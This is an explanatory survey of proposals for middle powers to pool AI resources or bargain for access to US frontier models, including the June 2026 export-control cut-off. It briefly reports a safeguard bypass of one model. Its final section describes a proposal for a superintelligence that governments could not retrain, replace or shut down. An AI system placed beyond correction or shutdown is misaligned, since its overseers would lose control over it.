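# Middle-power coalitions in AI governance between the United States and China

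## Why states outside the United States and China consider joining forces on AI

Middle-power coalitions in AI governance are groups of states, intended to exclude the United States and China, that would pool money, technology or diplomatic influence to keep access to advanced AI and a say in its rules. Most are still only proposals. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Other countries buy these models, download them where the developer permits it, or go without. Since 2023, researchers and officials have suggested ways to change this, from owning a laboratory jointly to negotiating as a bloc. The discussion gained a concrete example in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two leading American models and the developer had to switch them off for everyone.

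### Middle powers and bridge powers

In this debate, a middle power is an advanced or large economy other than the United States and China that has useful AI assets but no frontier developer of its own. The usual examples are Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. The label is loose enough to include the Netherlands, whose importance rests largely on one manufacturer of chip-making machines, as well as France and Canada, where Mistral and Cohere build models, though not at the frontier.

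*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower term than "middle power". It defines an "AI bridge power" as a country that has significant talent, data and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) but lacks the scale to sustain frontier development independently. The memo doesn't list these countries, but France, Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea plainly fit the criteria, and India probably does. A state whose only strength is cheap energy, or one link in the chip supply chain, could be a middle power without being a bridge power. The narrower definition picks out the states that could contribute to a shared model, so it also favours building one as the remedy.

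### The distribution of compute

According to figures used by Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) had 79,000 combined. The H100 is an Nvidia processor, and analysts commonly compare stocks of AI chips by converting them into the number of H100s with roughly the same computing power. By this measure, the United States had nearly fourteen times the computing power of its six G7 partners combined, and China had about three times.

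These numbers come from a database of individual chip clusters maintained by Epoch AI, a research group. The database omits clusters that the group does not know about, and owners in some countries may be more secretive than in others. The comparison also leaves out South Korea, India, the Gulf states and every EU member outside the G7. A second estimate in the same memo is similar, putting the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

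The figure for the six smaller G7 economies is low enough that a single project can raise it noticeably. Jupiter, a German public supercomputer, has 24,000 processors. Noetra, a Japanese industrial consortium, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. But the United States and China are also building. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. Private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding.

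Countries differ less in the number of notable AI models they produce than in the resources they put in. South Korea's science ministry, drawing on a list from Epoch AI, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model, and Brookings does not place the Korean models on a par with the best American and Chinese systems. Still, a country can evidently do respectable work with a small fraction of American resources. It cannot easily keep pace with the frontier year after year, because training a model costs a mid-sized country as much as a large one, regardless of how many people will use it.

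### Dependence or weakness

According to Abecassis and colleagues, a mid-sized state acting alone has two bad options. One is to buy American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them. The foreign supplier or its government could then copy sensitive data that passes through the models, degrade or end the service, hold back the best capabilities, or worsen the terms of trade. The supplier's decisions about what a model should prioritise or suppress also carry over into every product built on it. Public services are especially exposed because citizens cannot switch to another provider, such as a different tax office.

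A state can instead limit its use of foreign AI systems, but it then risks falling behind in productivity, science and defence. It could, for example, be left with conventional protections that no longer stop AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the leading states also use AI to speed up their own AI research, the gap widens the longer the state holds back.

This dilemma is real, but the blueprint overstates it, because open-weight models lie between the two options. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and no foreign government can switch that copy off remotely. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences forbid some uses (Meta's Llama rules out most military ones), that open models trail closed ones, and that security agencies will press developers to stop publishing once the models become dangerous enough. They are inconsistent about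 the lag, putting it at more than six months in one passage and at three months for certain capabilities in another. Brookings partly takes the opposite view, accepting that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain and that this weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

A government that relies on open-weight AI models has more options than a strict choice between dependence and weakness would allow, but it has no assurance that next year's weights will be published. A handful of foreign companies decide whether to keep publishing them, and their governments can overrule those decisions.

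### Four ways to respond

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), assumes that no middle power can escape dependence altogether. It describes four strategies for managing that dependence: specialise, align, hedge or share.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan is the largest contract chipmaker. Few governments can predict which companies will be indispensable in the 2030s, and a country can let such a company be sold without recognising its importance. Chatham House counts Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic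 loss for the United Kingdom.

A state can align with one superpower in return for access, security and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position. It offered capital and energy, became the first foreign partner in the American data-centre programme Stargate, and obtained infrastructure and advanced models in exchange. The arrangement lasts only as long as the United States is willing and able to supply these, and the Emirates has few options if American priorities change.

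Japan is the paper's example of hedging. It uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and funds Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging requires the technical skill to make rival suppliers' systems work together, and it can make all the suppliers suspicious at once.

States that join forces on AI pool resources and negotiate as a bloc. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, common research funds and a single AI law, though Chatham House does not expect it to become a leader in frontier AI. The main benefit is defensive, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate or coerce a state that belongs to a group. For this to work, the members must face a common threat, trust each other enough to coordinate and have some means of enforcing discipline. Small groups can probably meet these conditions more easily than the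 EU's 27 states.

In practice, governments mix these strategies. Japan hedges, but it also supplies materials and equipment that chipmakers need, and it has signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The coalition proposals are based on sharing but add elements of specialisation, because a bloc that controls nothing the superpowers want has little to bargain with.

### From CERN for AI to Davos

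The earliest proposals did not focus on middle powers. In 2023 several researchers suggested an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva, and some of them hoped that the United States and China would both take part. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council with a similar model in mind. Her proposal was regional and was intended in large part to make Europe more competitive.

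In 2025, the case for joining forces shifted towards protection from the United States and China. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) said the US government and American technology companies were trying to make other countries choose between the two as suppliers. Two months later, AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) warned that the two powers might leave other countries few options once they had settled on their own strategies. In November, the Oxford blueprint set out a plan for a jointly built frontier model.

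Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known political case for middle-power coalitions at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that great powers had begun to use economic integration as a weapon, and that middle powers negotiating alone with a hegemon do so from weakness and compete to be the most accommodating. He proposed shifting coalitions, with different partners for different issues. He spoke only briefly about AI, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. His reasoning about bilateral bargaining applies to AI almost unchanged. It also reveals a weakness of any coalition, since a better private offer can tempt each member away.

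### The cut-off of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Fearing misuse, Anthropic kept it from the public and in April 2026 gave it to about 50 organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The announcement did not name the countries, but the Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Selected organisations in these countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and health care, received access by the company's permission and not through an agreement between governments.

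On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received an export-control directive, an order that restricts supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

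A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the cut-off. Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker public models could find the same flaws, while a senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's handling of the problem. The cut-off was also incomplete. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

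The restrictions came off in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported.
- On the same day OpenAI confined its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes this to a government request and objects to such a process as a long-term default.
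- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.
- On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.

For foreign customers, the terms of the settlement matter as much as the dates. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions. In OpenAI's case, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no permission "is required or granted" for a release. That may be formally correct, since an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing, but customers abroad still had to wait.

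The episode established that the US government can withdraw a commercial model from foreign users within hours, by letter, with no exemption for allies. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The episode also showed who regains access first. Companies are unlikely to resist much on behalf of their foreign customers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing and had good reason to avoid open hostility with the administration. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) conclude in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that many countries can use frontier AI only for as long as Washington allows it.

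The eighteen-day loss of access to Fable 5 in June is weak evidence of how much harm dependence on American models could do. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so hardly anyone can have built an essential service on it, and older models from Anthropic and its competitors kept running. Losing all American models at once, along with the cloud services they run on, would be far more serious. The government's stated concern was a security flaw, not a dispute with allies, and American customers lost access too. The episode is also awkward for advocates of a shared model, because a coalition system a few months behind the frontier would have offered roughly what was still on sale. The case for negotiated guarantees of access seems stronger, provided a guarantee would survive a national-security order.

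A coalition could pool money and compute to train a model that its members control. American chip companies need Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory, so a coalition could instead trade continued supply for access to frontier models. Or its members could push together for standards and treaties that would, at best, bind the United States and China as well. These coalitions need not have the same members, since the Netherlands is crucial to a bargain over chips but much less so to a training run.

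## Building a frontier model together

The most ambitious proposal is the jointly owned frontier model in the Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues. Seven months later, a sceptic estimated that a full programme would cost about $500 billion.

### Sharing a fixed cost

The economic argument for collaboration is that training a frontier model costs the same however many countries use it, so five countries that train one together can split a bill that each would otherwise pay in full. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. They doubt that any bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a war economy.

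Members would pool compute, researchers and data. The chips could be spread across several countries, because engineers can link data centres across borders for a shared training run, and each site can handle fine-tuning and everyday use by itself. Concentrated clusters still perform somewhat better, and researchers need colleagues nearby, so the blueprint proposes a "semi-distributed" structure with a few core facilities rather than one per member. Pooling data would help less than pooling chips, since most training data is already public. The main expenses are cleaning the data and paying experts to label examples, and members could share that cost.

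Each member would contribute money, equipment, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion. Appointed managers would run the project under the oversight of member states.

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as precedents but concede that both would need significant changes to keep pace with AI. CERN offers a formula for proportional contributions, but it has no commercial rival and publishes its findings, whereas AI developers depend on trade secrets. Airbus is the closer match, because European governments backed a company that had to win customers from American manufacturers. Brookings points out that Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and launch customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt at a federated cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. It never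 produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

### The count of 87 researchers

According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They infer that bridge powers could "call home" a large share of the field's leaders, perhaps a majority.

The figure supports much less than that. The count covers the 100 most-cited people who carried the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025, and it includes anyone who met either condition, so a French-born scientist who has spent twenty years at a Californian company and an American professor in Zurich would both count. The total does not show how many of the 87 already work in a bridge power, or how many of the others would move. It also includes people from Russia, Iran and all the other countries that nobody has proposed as members.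 Citation counts mostly favor older work, and many of the engineers who now train frontier models publish little about how they do it.

Many leading AI researchers have personal ties to countries other than the United States and China. Whether those ties would lead them to join a middle-power project depends on pay, computing power and confidence in the project's leaders.

### A $500 billion programme

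In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) tried to estimate the cost of a joint project a few days after the June cut-off. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, would rather see allies negotiate for access to American models. His case for a joint project is that a state needs its own frontier model at almost any price if the best models bring decisive economic and military advantages and no ally can rely on Washington to supply them.

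He lists the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since all three need American security guarantees and may expect better terms from a bilateral deal. They could join later at a higher price. Other countries could buy guaranteed access, a tier below membership and without full voting rights.

The project would look like a private AI company, with a small group of founders in charge and governments kept at a distance. Each member would appoint a senior "czar" to carry messages between its ministers and the company. To discourage defection, members would make most of their contributions of money, staff and infrastructure at the start and could not withdraw them. They would own shares in the company, but a state that left early would lose what it had put in.

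Leicht gives these estimates for the first four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---:|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Political compensation | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Early compute, before the new data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 |
| Power and grid | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

"Political compensation" means electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and money for people the project harms. Leicht frankly calls it a package of bribes. It exceeds the wage bill. The coding agents are American AI systems that would write much of the project's software until the project had its own agents.

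He claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude, and some of the arithmetic is loose. At his own pay rates of $5–8 million a year, 150 senior researchers would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, yet he allows $10 billion. This error hardly matters, because chips and data centres make up more than half the total. Delay matters more. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast on AI, he guessed that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost, as chips grew scarcer and American labs pulled further ahead.

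### Why the blueprint's figures are so much lower

The blueprint's figures of $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion cover one training run and one cluster, respectively. A leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year, in addition to failed experiments. Abecassis and colleagues started from an estimated $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and multiplied by 2.4 for each year to 2028. For the cluster, they started from $3 billion and multiplied by 1.9 for each year. The training figure excludes salaries but includes a share of the hardware cost, so adding the two figures would count some of the chips twice.

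Leicht priced a four-year programme with enough computing power for research, training and the project's own coding agents. His estimate for chips and data centres alone would pay for 13 to 15 of the blueprint's 2028 clusters. The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because Abecassis and colleagues also expect infrastructure to cost tens of billions and call for continuous research. But a government that budgeted $6.6 billion to reach the frontier would need about 75 times as much by Leicht's estimate. The blueprint's price for a single run may also be too low. It projected $1.15 billion for 2026, while its own notes cite Anthropic's chief executive as expecting runs of $5–10 billion by then.

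### Buying chips from a reluctant supplier

Both plans depend on American processors. Abecassis and colleagues mention this mainly in their notes, while Leicht treats it as the hardest part of getting the compute. An administration that restricts exports of a frontier model has little reason to let Nvidia supply a foreign project to build an equivalent.

He proposes that if Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would threaten to hold back supplies that American chip companies need, starting with Dutch lithography machines and raw materials. The United States would only have to let sales continue, and Nvidia would have a strong interest in lobbying for that. But the threat would work best if it included Korean memory chips and Japanese materials, which come from two of the countries he expects to stay out. It would also use up bargaining power that members could have put toward getting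 access to American models.

Leicht presents the scheme both as a plan for governments with the will to carry it out and as a demonstration that its real requirements make success unlikely. He told 80,000 Hours that he predicts it will not happen. He could think of no treasury that would gladly borrow its share for a venture with no clear market and constant exposure to American pressure.

### Europe's gigafactories

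Leicht's programme needs about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, the generation after the H100. The closest middle-power project under way is the EU's gigafactory programme, which supports very large AI data centres. According to Sieker (2025), the plan in 2025 was for five sites with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents each. The Oxford blueprint relied on having these sites by 2027.

The EU invited bids on different terms in July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), issued by the EU's joint supercomputing body, provide for four medium and three large projects:

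| Per project | Medium (4) | Large (3) | All seven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum chips, first phase (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips, full scale (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money for expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |

Even at full scale, the required minimum is a fifth of Leicht's number, and the gap in computing power is wider because a Blackwell chip is much faster than an H100. As a rough check, the seven projects must together support about 0.9 gigawatts of computing load, while Leicht's would draw 5 to 6. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but they get no extra EU money for doing so.

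The expansion is also uncertain. Only the first €1 billion is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The EU can contribute at most 17% of the cost of a project's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that contribution, so private investors would have to provide most of the money. Bids for the large projects were due on 3 December 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for medium projects moved to February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028. By then Europe may have less than half the capacity that the blueprint projected for a year earlier.

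More chips alone would not turn the programme into a joint laboratory. Separate consortia will own the sites, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. If a government wanted a whole site for a large training run, EuroHPC JU would require the operator only to make its best efforts to provide it. American cloud companies may rent capacity as anchor customers, and their services need not meet the general sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen their users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the programme may end up needing the business of the same companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce.

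### Stopping short of the frontier

A coalition that cannot raise $500 billion might settle for a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier at lower cost. Leicht thinks this would be a mistake.

He told 80,000 Hours that people use the term for two different businesses. The first does all its own research more slowly than the leaders, spends almost as much as they do, and never has a model that customers prefer. The second imitates the leaders and can save money, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. But it can imitate only what it can see, and the leaders may stop selling their best systems.

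He argues from this that if Washington cuts off access to frontier models, imitation becomes very difficult, and a second-best model offers little protection against rivals that have the best. If Washington leaves access open, he argues, a country does better to buy American models and spend the savings on deploying them. He also expects followers to lose ground as the leading laboratories use unreleased models to speed up their own research.

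The dilemma omits intermediate cases, such as Washington cutting off access for a few weeks or allowing sales to foreign companies but not to foreign governments. In such cases, a hospital network or tax office would benefit from a six-month-old model that no foreign supplier could withdraw. Leicht accepts that followers have such uses and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but he rejects a large joint project that aims for second place.

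Abecassis and colleagues argue that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because a partnership that missed the frontier could still attract researchers from abroad, assemble good datasets and help governments use AI well. But they also say that only frontier-competitive models would reduce members' exposure to dependence and weakness. They therefore concede most of Leicht's point, since protection from those two dangers was the reason for the project. Governments could probably get many of the side benefits more cheaply through research grants and ordinary data centres.

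Open-weight models further weaken the case for building a follower model, because they cost a government little more than the hardware and staff to run them. Brookings recommends using American, Chinese or other open models wherever that is secure and cheap, rather than duplicating them for symbolic reasons. If developers stopped publishing, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind newer models every month.

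A coalition follower therefore makes most sense as insurance against the end of open publishing, and governments should judge its cost as such. A modest team able to continue training from the last published weights would cover part of the risk. If the coalition also published its own models, the US government would probably object. Leicht explained to 80,000 Hours that a follower four months behind would leave American security agencies only four months to prepare for each dangerous new capability before everyone had it, and American companies only four months to profit from each new model.

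### Industrial AI and public purchasing

Brookings proposes a different product, mainly industrial AI for factories, power grids, railways, ports and hospitals. Under its plan for "modular sovereignty", middle powers would pool only what requires scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, and each country would keep control of its own applications. American platforms are less entrenched in these industrial settings, and European, Japanese and Korean firms hold operating data that outsiders cannot collect from the internet. China is the stronger competitor, having accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The coalition would therefore avoid competing on price and focus on buyers who care which country's law governs their supplier.

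Governments would provide the first customers. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, so 0.5% of that would equal the €10 billion of public money planned for the gigafactories. Participating states would commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications and robotics, and would open their tenders to one another's firms. Companies could then borrow against the contracts. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the Brookings proposal would rely on the exceptions for national security.

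Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as the moonshot, and admits that existing European and national instruments can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Unlike a frontier project, it can be funded in stages, with benefits that don't depend on training a frontier model. A railway, for example, can use a good maintenance system even if the coalition never trains one.

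Brookings suggests starting with Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and other physical machines and whose core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. The government programme behind it commits ¥1 trillion, including ¥387.3 billion in the first year, according to the market-research firm IDC (2026). Noetra aims to produce a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. All 44 of its investors are Japanese, so it has not yet tested whether governments can share control. Brookings would like a small group of governments and industrial firms to finance a first joint project based on Noetra's work and admit others later.

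Noetra is vulnerable because it depends on a US company for its hardware. NVIDIA is to supply the 27,500 processors in Noetra's planned cluster (NVIDIA, 2026), less than 1% of the number of chips in Leicht's plan. The US government could delay delivery, attach conditions or block a later expansion. Brookings recommends that members buy and stockpile chips together and support other manufacturers, including Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, but it does not expect these measures to close the gap in frontier compute. Chips that Noetra has already installed would keep running through an export ban, whereas it could lose access to a model it uses over the internet. Noetra is therefore most exposed before the chips arrive. The trade publication Verdict reports that construction will begin in April 2027 and the centre will open in June 2028.

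## Trading supply-chain positions for access to frontier models

Noetra needs American processors, but American chip companies need foreign suppliers too. A country that supplies them could give up on building its own frontier model and negotiate an access deal, in which it gives something of value in return for guaranteed use of American frontier models. Such a deal would cost far less than a laboratory, but the June cut-off showed that access is hard to guarantee.

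### Leicht's roadmap

More than a year before he priced the joint laboratory, Leicht advised middle powers against building frontier models at all. His roadmap of February 2025 has four steps:

1. Stay out of the race, and buy only enough compute to run essential AI services at home.
2. Find a sector outside AI that limits what cheap intelligence can achieve in the real world, and that matters in the rivalry between the United States and China.
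3. Strengthen that sector within months, borrowing money if necessary.
4. Trade it early for chips, model access and protection, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

The second step relies on scarce inputs becoming more valuable when another input becomes cheap. An AI system might design a vaccine quickly, but somebody still has to manufacture it. Leicht's candidates for these scarce inputs include the chip supply chain, industrial data, robotics and factories. Germany or Japan, for instance, would automate its industry further, secure the energy to expand it and relax the rules that keep firms from using their operating data.

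His bargaining argument treats AI as a multiplier on industrial capacity. If the United States has *K* units of capacity and AI makes each one *A* times as productive, the total is *A × K*. An ally that increases *K* by 50% therefore raises the total as much as a 50% increase in *A* from better models. A superpower in a close race should be willing to offer something in return for the use of allied factories, and the United States has particular reason to do so because China has more industrial capacity.

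AI may also improve American factories until the United States no longer needs allied ones. Leicht replies that comparative advantage has survived earlier technological revolutions, so each country should still have something worth specialising in. That is probably true, but middle powers can bargain over access only if they sell something the buyer cannot easily do without.

### Buying American AI on negotiated terms

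*Import Imperatives* (Leicht, 2026) turns the fourth step into a plan for buying American AI. Countries now import AI mostly by downloading open-weight models, paying developers for each use, or buying ordinary subscriptions. None of these obliges the supplier to keep providing its models. Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with the leading developers, which would supply models to the state directly and set minimum guarantees for contracts with private firms. OpenAI's existing deals with individual countries are mostly too small for this. The nearest precedent is the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal, which had stalled by the time he wrote.

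The agreements would have to deal with three risks:

- **Overcharging.** A supplier could raise its prices or stop offering its best model. The remedy is to be able to switch, with data centres that are not tied to one developer and software that works with several models.
- **Rationing.** A supplier short of compute could divert it to American customers or to its own training runs. No country can stockpile AI services as it can oil, so it should buy from several companies that run their models in different places.
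- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht sees no full protection against this. He suggests secure domestic data centres for national-security work, and a fast follower such as Mistral that European allies would keep going as a shared fallback.

Rationing might be hard to detect. *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war*, in Tech Policy Press, describes a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows its service, lets accuracy decline or substitutes an older model while denying that anything has changed. A useful contract would therefore have to specify things the customer can measure, such as response times and model versions.

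The plan does less about the third risk. An agreement with a developer binds only the developer, and Anthropic had to obey the June order whatever it had promised its customers. A guarantee against a cut-off has to come from the US government, but a later administration could still invoke national security to override it. A middle power cannot rule this out, but it can try to ensure that the United States would lose a lot by breaking its promise.

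### Who holds the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain that few firms or countries can perform. The most important ones outside the United States and China are in chipmaking:

| Chokepoint | Main holder | Weakness as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands | Machines already in American and Taiwanese factories keep running |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | South Korea | The American company Micron also makes it |
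| Chip materials and production equipment | Japan | Many separate firms would have to act together |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American military support |

Longer lists of middle-power assets also include Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. These assets are valuable, but they are hardly chokepoints, because American laboratories can find energy, data and expertise elsewhere.

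Halting shipments of new lithography machines would probably take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, while halting memory shipments would hurt much sooner. Private companies own most of these supply-chain positions, so a government that wanted to withhold exports would need the legal power to do so, and would have to answer to the shareholders and workers who lost business.

### Data centres in exchange for access

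Countries without a chokepoint can offer electricity, land and capital. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, suggests that these countries help frontier developers build secure data centres on their territory in return for guaranteed access to the developers' models. The developers would get scarce compute, and having assets abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own governments. The United Arab Emirates has already made a broadly similar deal.

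A country that hosts a data centre can cut off its power, but the developer controls the model and must follow American law wherever the computers are. Hosting a data centre would therefore not by itself have preserved anyone's access in June. It does let the host damage the developer's business, which gives the developer a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf.

Forethought also suggests that countries could buy large stakes in AI companies in return for access guarantees, or adopt AI so widely that the companies could not afford to lose them as customers. But wide adoption also increases the damage a cut-off would do to the country.

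Hosting can also be unpopular. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested a proposed American-backed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Bargaining alone or as a bloc

A country that bargains alone can move quickly and ask for exactly what it needs. Chatham House accepts that aligning with one superpower can be the most rational choice for a state with an acute security threat or little technical capacity, though the junior partner may have to adopt rules and standards it dislikes. But a country bargaining alone also faces the full range of American pressure, including pressure unrelated to chips.

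The Netherlands is the standard example. *The Future's Not Set* (guywj, 2026) argues that ASML's monopoly gave the country almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and instead attracted more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate through defence, finance and trade. But the Dutch were resisting American demands to limit sales to China, not offering lithography machines in return for AI models, so the episode is only indirect evidence about access deals.

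guywj concludes that allies should pool their chokepoints and demand access together, a plan the essay calls a "leverage moonshot". If it worked, it would save them the $500 billion that Leicht's laboratory would cost. If Washington picked off the members one by one, they would have learned cheaply that a joint laboratory would fail too. And if the bloc held but could not secure lasting access, its institutions could go on to run the laboratory.

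Such a bloc could threaten to slow deliveries whenever Washington cut off any member. Or it could promise priority deliveries and strict policing of chip smuggling for as long as every member had access on the same terms as American firms. The threat would demand little of members until somebody tested it, and then their own exporters would lose sales. Keeping the promise would burden members every year, but it would give American chip companies a reason to defend the arrangement.

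Brookings warns against using chokepoints as "instruments of pressure", because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It expects even a cautious coalition might face licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs or pressure through security ties. This suggests that a failed long-shot attempt to gain leverage could have worse consequences than guywj suggests. Brookings would prefer to make mutual dependence "more visible, better organized", so that both sides have a reason for restraint. Yet dependence restrains Washington only if it believes the other side might act on it, so this gentler approach still relies on an implicit threat.

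### How a bloc could break: an illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agree to slow deliveries until Washington guarantees access for all three. Access is worth 10 units to each country, and holding out costs each 3 units in lost sales and American reprisals. The bloc has a 60% chance of success with three members and a 20% chance with two. While all three hold out, each country's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 units.

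Washington then offers South Korea alone an exemption from export controls on frontier models, together with new data-centre investment. The exemption is worth only 4 units because Washington can revoke it, and the investment is worth 2.

| Expected gain | South Korea stays | South Korea leaves |
|---|---:|---:|
| South Korea | 3 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 3 | −1 |
| Japan | 3 | −1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **4** |

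South Korea doubles its gain by leaving the bloc. The other two members then expect to lose by holding out, so they also give up and get nothing. After that, Washington has less reason to renew the exemption, and South Korea may have traded its place in the bloc for some data centres and a temporary licence.

Two commitments could change South Korea's choice. Members could pay a deposit and lose it if they left, much as Leicht proposed for the joint laboratory. They could also open their public purchasing to one another, as Brookings suggests, and exclude any member that left. If the deposit is 2 units and the purchasing is worth 2 units to each member, South Korea gets 5 by staying and 4 by leaving. Either measure alone would be too weak to keep it in. Washington could still raise its offer, so members would have to set these penalties according to the largest offer they expected.

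### The threat to turn to China

Forethought argues that middle powers have little leverage unless they have another option. Its plan assumes that American companies will probably be the first to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), but that the United States needs allies to be sure of beating China.

In the first stage, middle powers would support the United States and demand the same commercial access to frontier models as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they would demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could retaliate if Washington broke the agreement once it had superintelligence.

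The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes overwhelmingly powerful anyway. Middle powers would demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought admits that this might seem insane to Americans. To make the commitment binding, the US government would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the system, which means permanently handing political and military power to an AI. The arrangement would also be extremely difficult to verify.

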